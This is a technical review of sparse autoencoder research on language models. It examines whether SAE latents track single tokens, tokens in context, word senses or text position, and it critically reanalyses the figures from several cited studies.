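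Decoder alignment has a serious limitation of its own, however. It can select no more than about 1% of a layer's latents, because a latent has to be in the top 1% of its layer to qualify. Layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B has 328 selected latents out of 32,768, which is as many as the rule allows. The ceiling also undermines Cho and colleagues' conclusion, based on a comparison of SAE types at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, that the activation function hardly matters in the middle layers. Six of the eight SAEs with 16,384 latents scored between 0.92% and 0.99%, but SAEs with very different numbers of token latents could all have ended up just below 1%.

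For the same reason, the selected latents in Gemma-2-2B were bound to look more evenly spread across layers than those in GPT-2, which Cho and colleagues counted by gap and purity. Gemma's layer 0 also isn't equivalent to GPT-2's, because GemmaScope uses the residual stream after the first layer.

Gemma may still have fewer single-token latents. Its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, but each of these GemmaScope dictionaries has only 16,384 latents, so most tokens can't have a latent to themselves. The dictionaries are also smaller relative to the model, at 7 times the dimension of the residual stream for the 2B model and under 5 times for the 9B model, compared with 32 times for GPT-2. If the power of 0.3 applied across models, this difference in relative size would account for a factor of about 1.6 between GPT-2 and the 2B model, and much less between the two Gemma models. The evidence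 for an effect of model size itself is weak, because there are only three models, their dictionaries differ in relative size, and GPT-2 has a different vocabulary from the two Gemma models.

### What happens when the latents are removed

A count can't show whether a model uses the information in a latent, so Cho and colleagues tested this by ablating (removing) latents one at a time. Wherever latent i was active, they subtracted its contribution f_i d_i from the residual stream and ran the rest of the model. They then measured the change in the logit of the latent's token, the model's raw score for that token before conversion to a probability. As controls, they removed other latents of similar strength from the same SAE.

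The test covered 208 conditions, each one layer of one combination of model and SAE. In 178 of them, removing a single-token latent lowered its token's logit significantly more than removing controls did. The single-token latents were chosen by decoder alignment, so they are a different set from the 364.

The median change in the token's logit was −0.0024 for GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, which lowers the token's odds by about 0.2% if the other logits stay the same. For LlamaScope on Llama-3.1-8B it was −0.37, which lowers them by about 31%. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the average change was larger in late layers, at −0.262 in the last quarter compared with −0.020 in the first. Early removals disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as late removals did.

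The logit in this experiment is a strange measure of whether the model needs a word, because a GPT-style model's logits at any position score the next token. Where a latent for "bank" fires, the current token is usually "bank", so the experiment mostly measures how strongly the model predicts a second "bank" right after the first, not whether it can still interpret the "bank" it has just read.

Some of the effect may arise because the selected decoder directions resemble the token's embedding. The Gemma models use the same vectors to embed tokens and to score them at the output, so subtracting such a direction near the end of the model tends to lower that token's score directly. Cho and colleagues checked this with controls whose decoder directions were as similar as possible to the token's embedding. Single-token latents still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers, but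 close matches were scarce. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the controls were much less similar to the embedding than the single-token latents were, yet they lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, more than two thirds of the 1.91 for single-token latents.

Cho and colleagues also ranked tokens by applying the model's output scoring directly to the residual stream at the layer of the ablation. They count a latent's token as "recovered" if its rank stays within twice its original value. Tokens recovered for 96–98% of latents in LlamaScope, compared with 62–71% for GemmaScope on the two Gemma-2 models, and they conclude that LlamaScope's latents are locally redundant. The term "recovered" is misleading, because the ranking is done before any later layer could compensate for the ablation. The result means that the rest of the residual vector still pointed towards the token. It is also in some tension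 with the logit results, in which LlamaScope on Llama-3.1-8B had the largest median drop of the seven combinations that covered a model's full depth.

GemmaScope's result on Gemma-3-1B, 91%, is closer to LlamaScope's than to the other GemmaScope results. LlamaScope and GemmaScope also cover different models, so the difference between them could come from either the SAE or the model.

Comparisons on the same model show that the effect of removing a latent depends on the SAE. Cho and colleagues matched 627 latents from BatchTopK and GemmaScope by model, layer and token, and removing the BatchTopK latents did more damage. The sparsity limit also mattered. At layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the average change was −0.152 for a TopK SAE with 25 active latents per token and −0.036 for one with 100. One explanation is that the SAE with more active latents divides the information about a token among more of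 them, so removing one has less effect. The model is identical in both cases, so the effect of removing one latent reflects how the SAE divides up the vector as much as how the model uses the word.

### Which latents reappear in a new training run

Retraining an SAE with a different random seed changes some of its latents, including some of its token latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same data and settings but different starting values. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

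To see what these latents respond to, Gerasimov and colleagues measured token entropy. If π(v) is the share of a latent's active positions where the current token is v, then

H = −Σ π(v) ln π(v)

A latent that fires only on "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often on 20 tokens has an entropy of ln 20, or about 3.0. The measure covers every position where the latent is active, however weakly, whereas gap and purity depend on the 20 strongest activations.

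They report lower token diversity among the unstable latents, but both groups contained a low-entropy cluster and a high-entropy cluster. Unstable latents ranged from punctuation and formatting to word fragments, while stable ones ranged from single words and close synonyms to broader concepts with many wordings. Many token latents are therefore stable, including some automatically labeled as latents for the words "firm" and "lock".

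The labels differ more clearly in the kind of surface form they mention. "Substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. In 88 of 100 cases, GPT-5 correctly identified from the label alone whether a latent was stable. These figures depend on the accuracy of the labels, though Gerasimov and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring labels from the word counts.

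The latents that change from run to run are thus often those for word fragments, such as "wr" or "Tro" at the start of a word. The lone-token test counts these latents. Cho and colleagues' whole-word rule doesn't reliably exclude them, because a token for the start of a word usually includes the leading space even when it is only a fragment. Either method could therefore give similar totals in two runs even though some individual latents differ.

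Together, the decoder directions of unstable latents still covered much the same region of the residual stream in every run, so these latents weren't random. That region had fewer effective dimensions than the one for stable latents. In a synthetic dataset, Gerasimov and colleagues confined 20 of 100 true features to a two-dimensional subspace. SAEs reliably found the other 80, but each run divided that subspace differently. Something similar may happen with word fragments, where one run could have a latent for "Tro" and another a latent for a slightly different set of beginnings.

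Masking the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues masked four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because the unstable ones fire less often. The share of unstable latents fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10 in SAEs of the same width. It was below 1% in SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, but these reconstructed less accurately.

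### Firing for a token and ignoring context

Two further measures address content more directly. Ma and colleagues calculated the share of a latent's total activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. That share was more than half for between 30% and 78% of their candidate "reasoning" latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They selected latents that respond more to reasoning texts, so the range doesn't apply to a whole dictionary.

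Wang and colleagues instead counted latents that surface form cannot explain. They sampled 1,000 latents from a BatchTopK SAE for layer 21 of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and collected ten texts that strongly activated each one. A latent passed their blinded test if at least six of its texts shared a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain. In total, 17.2% passed. The other 82.8% are not all token latents, because a latent also failed if it never fired or if its texts had nothing in common. Some that passed may represent a grammatical function, since the test accepted functional concepts as well as semantic ones.

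Purity, entropy and token concentration all start from the moments when a latent is active and describe the tokens found there:

P(token | latent active)

A token latent has to satisfy a condition in the opposite direction, in every context:

P(latent active | token, context) ≈ 1

A latent that fires on only one token may still not fire on most occurrences of that token. Suppose "bank" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, and a latent fires only on the 50 occurrences about rivers. Its purity is 1 and its token entropy is 0, but it doesn't fire on the other 95% of occurrences. The lone-token test starts from the token, but only tests it without context. The river latent also counts as a single-token latent under this test if it fires weakly on "bank" alone.

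Cho and colleagues' data include a likely case. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, decoder alignment selected a BatchTopK latent as a single-token latent for "al". Its automatic label is "et al. citation abbreviation". If the label is right, the latent depends on the word before "al". Checking this would require testing the latent on a phrase like "al dente".

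## Latents that respond to one token in a particular context

The "et al." latent seems to depend on both a token and its context. Such latents are very common. Bricken and colleagues drew attention to them in their 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, where one latent fired on "the" in mathematical writing and another on "<" in HTML. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. These SAEs reconstructed the activations of the model's 512 feed-forward neurons, not the residual stream, which affects how such latents can be explained.

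### Evidence that the context matters

Bricken and colleagues ran their most thorough checks on four latents, one each for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). They measured each latent's specificity and sensitivity, and checked that it changed the model's predictions in the expected way, that no single neuron matched it, and that a similar latent appeared in a second model trained from a different random seed.

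All four latents respond to a context, not to one token within it, and a simple formula can recognise the text involved. For a string s, Bricken and colleagues estimated

log(P(s | context)/P(s))

which is high if s is much more likely in that context than in text generally. The DNA latent had a correlation of 0.8 with this score. The base64 latent had only 0.38, which they attribute mostly to the score being too broad, since it also picked up hexadecimal strings, which have a latent of their own.

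A comparable formula for mathematical prose would be hard to write, so the evidence for the latent for "the" in mathematical text comes mainly from its effect on predictions. It makes "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely as the next word. A latent for "the" in machine-learning text, from a larger dictionary, does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". These effects are good evidence that the context matters, because SAE training doesn't use the model's predictions. They don't show how often the mathematical latent fails to activate on "the" in mathematical text.

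The latent also fires on words such as "this" and "special" when a noun phrase follows, though less strongly than on "the". It may therefore be more accurate to describe it as predicting a mathematical noun phrase, with "the" as the most common cue.

### How larger dictionaries split latents

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same model. With 512 latents, one latent fired on all base64 text. With 4,096, there were three base64 latents, and with 16,384 there were many more, a pattern they call feature splitting.

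Of the three base64 latents, one fired more on letters and another fired more on digits. The digit latent relies on how the tokenizer usually merges two consecutive digits into one token, so a single-digit token implies that the next token is not a digit. The third latent fired on base64 that decodes to readable text. Splitting can therefore separate a context by its surface form or by something closer to its content.

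Latents for single tokens also split as the dictionary grows. The smallest dictionary had latents that seemed to fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, while larger dictionaries had many "P" latents for different contexts. Latents in one dictionary can also merge into a single latent in the next, so the splitting doesn't form a simple tree.

This result may be compatible with those of Dooms and Wilhelm and of Cho and colleagues, who found more single-token latents in larger SAEs. A larger dictionary could divide its latent for a common token by context and also give a rarer token its first latent. The studies also used different parts of the model.

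### Does such a latent represent content?

One could argue that a latent for "the" in physics texts represents content, because the context determines whether it fires. When it is active, the text is probably about physics, so it can help identify a passage's topic even though "the" is not a physics term.

The opposing view is that the dictionary has split physics across several latents, with one for "the" in physics texts, another for "of" and another for the comma. None of them fires throughout a physics text, so no single latent represents physics. An engineer who searches the dictionary for "physics" might pick one of these latents, and would then miss the topic at most tokens.

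Both descriptions are accurate, because the latent is selective for physics and its activation also depends on the token. The disagreement matters most to people who rely on single latents, for example to monitor or steer a model.

### A joint code and a separate code

A small example shows why training can favour the pieces. Suppose that a text can have one of 10 topics and that each token is one of 20 common words, with all combinations equally likely. The activation is

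x = w + t

where w is a direction for the word and t is a direction for the topic. All 30 directions are perpendicular and have length 1.

A dictionary could use 30 separate latents, one for each word and one for each topic, and every token would activate two. It could also use 200 joint latents, one for each combination of word and topic, and every token would activate only one. A joint latent has the decoder direction (w + t)/√2, which also has length 1, and its activation is √2.

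| | Separate code | Joint code |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 30 | 200 |
| Latents active per token | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation per token | 2 | 1.41 |
| Share of a topic's tokens that its best single latent covers | 100% | 5% |

Both codes reconstruct x perfectly. The joint code has half as many active latents and about 29% less total activation, so a penalty on either quantity favours it. In a TopK SAE, the joint code frees one active latent for other information. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same incentive with an example in which a latent for "red triangle" replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

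The loss doesn't penalize dictionary size, but the size is fixed in advance, so each joint latent takes a place that another latent could have had. A joint latent saves one activation each time its combination occurs. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens and physics makes up 1% of the text, "the" in physics accounts for one token in 2,000. A word that makes up one token in 100,000 would appear in physics only once in 10 million tokens, if it were equally common in all topics. A joint latent for that word would therefore save far fewer activations. This would explain why Bricken and colleagues found so many latents for "the", "a", "of" and full stops.

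A real dictionary may therefore mix the two codes. It could have a general physics latent for rarer words and joint latents for the most common ones. The general latent would then not activate on "the" and "of", much as Chanin and colleagues' "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short".

The topic is still easy to read from the joint code if one uses more than one latent. The sum of the 20 latents for physics detects every physics token, but it is hard to know which 20 to add. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports that SAEs trained on an artificial dataset with four underlying features learned combinations of those features. In a discussion of that result, Anders noted that one could recover an original feature by averaging two of the combinations. He didn't know how to do the same for "the" given only latents for "the" in contexts A, B and C, and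 he wasn't sure that "the" was a real feature of language models.

In the 200-latent example, subtracting the vector for "the" in mathematics from the vector for "the" in physics would leave the difference between the physics and mathematics vectors, and doing the same for "of" would leave the same difference. Anders worries that real directions don't combine this simply.

### Whether the model or the SAE joins them

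The example assumes that the language model keeps the word and the topic separate and that the SAE joins them. Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility and suggested that, if so, better training methods might recover the separate features. They also thought that the model itself probably joins the word and the topic, at least to some extent, because this allows sharper predictions.

In a one-layer transformer, each latent adds an approximately fixed amount to each possible next token's logit. Suppose a latent for "the" adds 1 to the logit of "Lagrangian" and a latent for physics adds 3, for a total of 4. If the best prediction after "the" in physics text requires 6, raising either amount would make "Lagrangian" too likely after "the" in cookery text or after other words in physics text. A joint feature for "the" in physics text can add the missing 2 without affecting those other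 cases.

This argument is most convincing for the last feed-forward block, which is the only one in a one-layer transformer. The residual stream carries the token's embedding directly to the output, so there is little need for the block to represent "the" alone. In the middle of a deeper model, later layers can still combine "the" with "physics", so the model could keep them separate for longer. Joint latents in the middle layers are therefore weaker evidence that the model combines token and context there.

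The angles between decoder directions could help settle the question. If the model adds a word direction to a topic direction, as in the example, the decoder directions for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If it multiplies them instead, the two decoder directions could be perpendicular. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) explains SAEs using tensor product representations, which combine each word with its role by multiplication and add the products. In its experiments, the correct features are pairs of a grammatical position and a word, such as "subject" with "actor". If a model works this way, a joint latent is the right unit rather than an SAE error.

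Bricken and colleagues found that similar latents had similar directions, which fits addition better than multiplication with perpendicular topics. However, they suspect the main reason is that similar latents have similar effects on the next token, so the finding isn't decisive.

### Keeping the word fixed and changing its sense

Another approach is to keep the token the same and test whether the latents change with its meaning. The evaluation by Minegishi and colleagues does this with sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset. In half of the pairs, the target word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half its meaning differs. Every target word is a single token in GPT-2 small.

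The test compares the latents that fire most strongly on the target word in each pair of sentences. An SAE passes on a pair if this top latent stays the same when the word keeps its meaning and changes when the meaning changes. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the SAE passes, so an SAE in which each word always had the same top latent would score 50%.

They tested three public SAEs, at layer 4 of GPT-2 small, layer 4 of Pythia 70M (a small research model) and layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B:

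| Model | Top latent changes when the meaning is the same | Top latent changes when the meaning differs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 28% | 32% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26% | 30% | 52% |

The GPT-2 SAE clearly responded to meaning, but its top latent was the same in 62% of the pairs with different meanings. In the other two SAEs, the top latent changed almost as often when the meaning stayed the same as when the meaning differed. A gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance with 556 pairs in each group.

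### Results by type of SAE, layer and component

Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small, mostly at layer 4. ReLU SAEs had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. F1 combines recall (the share of same-meaning pairs in which the top latent stayed the same) with precision (the share of pairs with an unchanged top latent that had the same meaning). They conclude that improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity doesn't necessarily improve the representation of meaning.

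F1 is a poor measure for this ranking because it gives high scores to top latents that never change. A dictionary with the same top latent for a word in every sentence would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. One JumpReLU SAE scored 0.667 with a recall of 0.995, so its top latent almost never changed, whatever the meaning. The TopK SAE with 384 active latents scored slightly lower, at 0.655. Yet its precision and recall imply that its top latent changed in 73% of the pairs with different meanings and 38% of those with the same meaning, for an accuracy of about 67%, compared with 50% for the JumpReLU SAE.

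ReLU's reported accuracy was 66% in what appears to be the same setup, although its F1 and recall imply about 72%. ReLU may still be the best of the three, but its advantage over TopK is uncertain.

These SAEs were also unusually dense. On average, 531 latents were active in the ReLU SAE and over 700 in the JumpReLU ones, although GPT-2 small's residual stream has only 768 dimensions. The TopK SAEs that Cho and colleagues compared had 25 and 100 active latents. The ranking might differ at that sparsity, where the pressure to use joint latents should be stronger.

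Larger dictionaries generally improved accuracy. At layer 4, accuracy was 60% for an SAE with 8 times as many latents as the residual stream has entries, 67% at 64 times, and 66% at 128 times. At layer 6, it rose from 50% at 8 times to 67% at 128 times and was still rising at the end. Splitting could eventually lower the score, because the dataset classes "space" in jungles and "space" between teeth as the same meaning, a gap, so separate latents for them would count as a failure.

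Apart from the rise in deeper layers, the results depended on which part of the model the SAE was trained on. At layer 4, the top latent differed between senses more often in an SAE trained on attention output than in SAEs trained on the feed-forward output or the residual stream. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that attention helps to distinguish the senses, which is plausible because attention brings in information from the surrounding words. But the attention SAE had a lower F1, mainly because its top latent also changed more often when the meaning stayed the same. Its latents may respond to the surrounding words in general rather than to the sense those words imply.

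### What a failure means

Suppose that "bank" activates a token latent at 10 in every sentence, a finance latent at 6 in sentences about lending, and a river latent at 6 in sentences about rivers. The token latent is always the strongest, so the SAE fails on every pair with different meanings, even though the second-strongest latent identifies the sense perfectly. An SAE can therefore score low on these pairs even if its latents separate token identity from content.

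The language model may also not yet distinguish the word's senses by layer 4, in which case the SAE could not separate them either. A linear probe on the original vectors would help to show whether the distinction is missing there or lost in the SAE. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning, and suggest comparing all active latents in future work.

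They did compare whole sets of latents by cosine similarity. For pairs of sentences with different meanings, the similarity was lower between the latents than between the model's own activations. They take this as evidence that the SAE separates the meanings. But the activations share a component that inflates their similarity, and the SAE can represent that component without using latents. The latents would therefore probably be less similar than the activations for pairs with the same meaning too.

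Passing the test can also be misleading. To see what the top latents represent, Minegishi and colleagues applied the model's output scoring to the latents' decoder directions. For "space" as outer space, the highest-scoring tokens included "flight" and "gravity". For "space" as a gap, they included "Layout" and "vacated". These latents seem to follow the word's meaning. But for "ball" as a formal dance, the top tokens were "oons", "istics" and "oon", with "park" in fifth place. Minegishi and colleagues link "park" to social gatherings, but the list looks more like completions of the string "ball", as in "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". The pair still counts as a success because the top latent changed between the two senses of "ball".

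### Senses that share a latent

Some latents combine different senses of a word. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, looked for such cases in an SAE for layer 20 of GPT-2 large. One latent responded to "too" in both "it was too hot" and "me too". Another responded to three uses of "let", including "Let's go" and "let" meaning "allow".

Levinson then trained a second SAE with a penalty on decoder directions that are easy to build from a small set of shared parts. This SAE had two latents for "too" and three for "let", which divided up each word's uses. These latents are more selective, but each still responds to a single word, so a latent for "too" meaning "also" would not necessarily fire on "as well".

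The new latents were also mostly harder to describe. Levinson scored each latent's automatic label on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance. The original "too" latent scored 0.73, and the two that replaced it scored 0.68 and 0.17. The original "let" latent scored 0.64, and its three replacements scored 0.65, 0.50 and 0.27. However, the average score over the whole dictionary rose slightly, from 0.230 to 0.248.

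Combining several features works better than relying on the strongest one. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) breaks down a model's score for a word into contributions from sparse features. For each sense of a word, it selects the eight features whose contributions best distinguish that sense in training sentences. It then assigns a new sentence to the sense whose eight features contribute most. This method identified the correct sense in 89.9%, 92.3% and 79.8% of sentences in three models. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Minegishi and colleagues, because the features come from the model's output layer rather than an ordinary SAE, and the sentences come from a different dataset.

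*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* found a similar pattern for grammar with ordinary SAE latents. Small groups of latents identified parts of speech well, but individual latents did not correspond to them one to one. Memorised words could not fully explain the result. A joint code would produce this pattern because it would spread each category across several latents.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

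Even a latent that seems to represent a specific thing may depend on the current token. In the discussion of a forum post on their method, *Tokenized SAEs infusing per token biases*, Dooms and Wilhelm described some earlier SAEs they had trained for GPT-2 with the single-token directions completely removed from the encoder. They explained that a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent fires separately on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", each time with help from the preceding context. Without the single-token directions, such latents tended not to fire directly, which made them harder to interpret.

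A latent fires when the contributions to its encoder add up to more than a threshold, so it can require both a particular token and a particular context. Suppose the threshold is 5, the token "Gate" contributes 4, and a passage about San Francisco contributes 3. The latent fires on "Gate" in that passage because the total is 7. It doesn't fire on "Gate" in a passage about gardens, where the total is 4, or on "ferry" in the San Francisco passage, where the total is 3. Removing the token's contribution from "Gate" in the San Francisco passage also leaves 3, so the latent stops firing there.

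Lowering the threshold to 2 would make the latent fire on "Gate" again, but also on "ferry" and every other word in the passage. If the context had contributed 6, the latent would have fired from context alone. The observation therefore suggests that context alone was usually not enough to make these latents fire.

Dooms and Wilhelm gave no figures, and the bridge may have been only an illustration. The latent they describe is also not the famous one in Anthropic's much larger model. A latent that fires on all three words of "Golden Gate Bridge" is broader than one that fires on "Gate" alone, but the three words still belong to one name. A better test of whether it represents the bridge itself would use a description that avoids the name, such as "the red suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay".

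## Latents that track position

The same word can produce different activations 10 tokens and 1,000 tokens into a text, even if it means the same thing in both places. In an SAE that separated meaning from position, some latents would represent position and the others would not vary with it. Several SAEs contain positional latents, but there is much less evidence on whether their other latents vary with position.

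### Position and context in the activations

An SAE can separate position from content only if the model's activations allow it. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, tested this without using an SAE. They ran thousands of texts through several transformers and split the vector at position t of text c into four parts:

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

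The first part, μ, is the average over all texts and positions. The position part, pos_t, is the average at position t over all texts, minus μ. The context part, ctx_c, is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The residual is what remains after subtracting these three parts.

Suppose one entry of the vector has these values in two texts:

| | Early | Late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
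| Finance text | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| River text | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Here μ is 4, the early position adds 2, and the finance text adds 1. These come to 7, so the early value of 8 in the finance text leaves a residual of 1.

In GPT-2, the position parts form a smooth curve that occupies only about 11 or 12 of the 768 dimensions. The context parts cluster by document, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 within a document and 0.1 between documents. Song and Zhong also report that the position and context parts are nearly orthogonal (perpendicular), but this is clearer in some models than in others:

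| Model | Cosine between position and context parts | Size of position part relative to activations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.76–0.84 |
| BERT | 0.04–0.05 | 0.76–0.78 |
| BLOOM | 0.15–0.16 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Llama 2 | 0.19–0.32 | 0.07–0.21 |

The ranges cover different text collections, and the sizes compare each set of vectors along its strongest direction. Song and Zhong give a random baseline of about 0.1 for the cosine. GPT-2 and BERT, which add a position vector to the input, have lower cosines than this, while BLOOM and Llama 2, which apply position inside attention, have higher ones. The overlap in Llama 2 is modest, since two vectors with a cosine of 0.32 share about 10% of their squared length. It varies so much between layers that a few layers may account for most of it. However, Song and Zhong describe the measure as an average in one place and as a maximum over all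 pairs in another. If it is an average, some pairs could overlap much more.

Two further results suggest that the position part is largely independent of the text's content. BLOOM's position parts stayed smooth and low-dimensional even when the input was random tokens. Song and Zhong divided attention scores into contributions from position and from everything else. In the examples they show, position accounted for most of the attention to neighbouring tokens, and the other contributions accounted for attention to identical tokens.

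An SAE could make use of this separation. Before the threshold, a latent with encoder direction w receives

w · h = w · μ + w · pos_t + w · ctx_c + w · resid_{c,t}

Position has no average effect on a latent if w · pos_t = 0 for every t. In GPT-2, this condition rules out only about 12 of the 768 dimensions. If the context parts are perpendicular to the position parts, the latent can avoid those dimensions without losing information about the text's average context, but the SAE's loss doesn't require it to do so.

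The decomposition has no separate term for the token. Song and Zhong note that the residual contains token-specific information. The context part averages over all the words in a text, so it may reflect vocabulary as much as meaning. Near-orthogonality therefore shows that position can be separated from a text's average context, but not that meaning can be separated from tokens.

Gao and colleagues found a partial division between two groups of latents. About a quarter of the latents lay mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, and each of these responded to the equivalent of fewer than 100 tokens. Latents in the larger group sometimes responded to the equivalent of up to 1,000. But the boundary was fuzzy, and responding to many tokens doesn't mean a latent represents a meaning.

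### An exact check at GPT-2's input

The input to GPT-2 small's first layer is just a token embedding plus a position vector, so there are only about 51 million possible inputs. That is few enough to run all of them through an SAE instead of sampling text.

One SAE for this layer has 24,576 latents and was trained on contexts of 128 tokens. To find its positional latents, one can average each latent's activation over the whole vocabulary at each position and take the highest of these averages:

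score_i = max over t of (average over tokens v of f_i(v, t))

A latent for "bank" scores close to zero because it is inactive on nearly every other token, while a positional latent scores high because it activates at particular positions whatever the token is. Only about 50 latents, or 0.2% of the dictionary, clearly have high scores.

Each positional latent is active over a range of neighbouring positions, and its activation rises and then falls across that range. There are fewer of these latents than positions, probably because neighbouring position vectors point in very similar directions. Separate latents for positions 40 and 41 would improve the reconstruction very little.

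When the position varies but the token doesn't, some latents stay at almost the same level across all 128 positions. These are token latents. Other, weaker latents rise and fall with position. This SAE therefore separates token from position fairly well up to the training length, but this is an easy case because the surrounding text has no effect at this layer.

### Failure beyond the training length

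After position 128, the separation breaks down. The reconstruction error exceeds that of a random vector of similar length. Positional latents for early positions fire again at late ones, and token latents fire on the wrong tokens. One latent that should respond to arrows such as "->" also fires on the fragment "leep" late in a text.

This probably happens because the SAE's training data did not include the later position vectors. Suppose the arrow latent fires when its input exceeds 3. The token "->" contributes 5 and "leep" contributes 1. Training kept the contribution of each of the first 128 positions between −0.2 and 0.2 but did not limit later ones. If position 600 contributes 2.5, the input for "leep" is 3.5 and the latent fires. If position 700 contributes −2.5, the input for "->" is only 2.5 and the latent does not fire.

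Position alone can therefore make a latent fire on the wrong token or miss the right one. An auto-interpretation label based on short excerpts from the start of texts would not reveal the problem. Other GPT-2 SAEs were also trained on short contexts, such as the 64-token contexts used by Gao and colleagues. They might fail similarly on longer texts, although activations in deeper layers are no longer a simple sum of token and position embeddings.

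The failure may not occur in rotary models, which don't add a position vector to the residual stream. At position 600, the input to their first layer is just the token's embedding, which may have appeared many times at earlier positions in the SAE's training data. SAEs for Pythia, a family of rotary models, don't seem to have this problem. A milder version is still possible in deeper layers, because attention can add positional information. If the activation along some direction grows with distance from the start of the text, long documents could produce values that never occurred in training.

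### Dense position latents in GPT-2

At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, some of the most frequently active latents track position. Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in several SAEs for this layer and found the same ones recurring:

| What the latent responds to | Share of tokens on which it is active |
|---|---|
| Later positions, increasingly strongly | about 40% |
| Earlier positions, excluding the first token | about 35% |
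| The first token | about 30% |
| Repetitive text, such as series of dates or chapter numbers | about 20% |

The early and late latents seem to reflect a gradual quantity that the SAE only partly represents. Gao and colleagues thought both would be active on more tokens if TopK did not remove their weaker activations.

The first-token latent also activates on later tokens. In a context of 64 tokens, the first token is 1.6% of the text, so about 95% of the latent's activations must be elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found that its activation on the first token was usually between 14.6 and 14.8, while its much smaller activations on later tokens looked uninterpretable. They suspect interference, meaning that other information in the model's activations overlaps with the latent's direction. To detect the first token reliably with this latent, a user would need to ignore the smaller activations,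 for example by counting only those above 14.

Position also affects how well these SAEs reconstruct the model's activations. Gao and colleagues found that activations at later tokens were harder to reconstruct and suggested that these activations contain more features. This is plausible because the model has more preceding text to use at later tokens. If they are right, the SAE has to represent more information there with the same number of active latents.

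### Position latents in Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from a model with rotary position embeddings. They studied dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, in the GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

For each dense latent, they took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and measured the projection of the residual-stream vector onto the latent's decoder direction. They compared this value with the token's distance from the start of the text, the last newline and the last full stop. The newline stood in for the start of a paragraph and the full stop for the start of a sentence.

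They used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 if the value always rises with distance and −1 if it always falls. Because it compares ranks, the rise or fall does not have to be linear. They classified a latent as positional if ρ was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

Latents that track distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10 of the 26-layer model, while those that track distance from the start of the whole text occur throughout the model.

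The cutoff is fairly lenient, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks. A latent that barely qualifies could mostly reflect something other than position. However, the positional latents formed visible groups of outliers, and the examples that Sun and colleagues show do follow position. The test also measures the decoder direction, not whether the latent fires. Sun and colleagues chose this because the direction can encode position even where the value is below the latent's threshold. The correlation is therefore better evidence about the model's activations than about when the latent fires.

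One latent at layer 5 was active at the beginning of paragraphs, and adding extra newlines for formatting did not affect it. Sun and colleagues infer that it tracks real paragraph breaks. If so, the model must use the text itself to tell where a new paragraph begins, and the position this latent tracks depends partly on content.

One of the sentence latents fires at the beginning of sentences, but it also fires strongly on topic sentences, which introduce what a paragraph is about. Sentence and paragraph latents are generally hard to tell apart, because a new paragraph usually follows a full stop. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of these latents may combine distance into the sentence with distance into the paragraph.

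### Are dense latents an artefact of training?

To find out whether dense latents come from the activations or from SAE training, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and identified the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The results were similar for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

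This is good evidence that dense latents reconstruct something in the activations and that training does not produce them on just any data. It is weaker evidence that the model itself has dense features, because removing the subspace also removes any sparse features inside it, and a dense latent could be a mixture of those. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are such mixtures.

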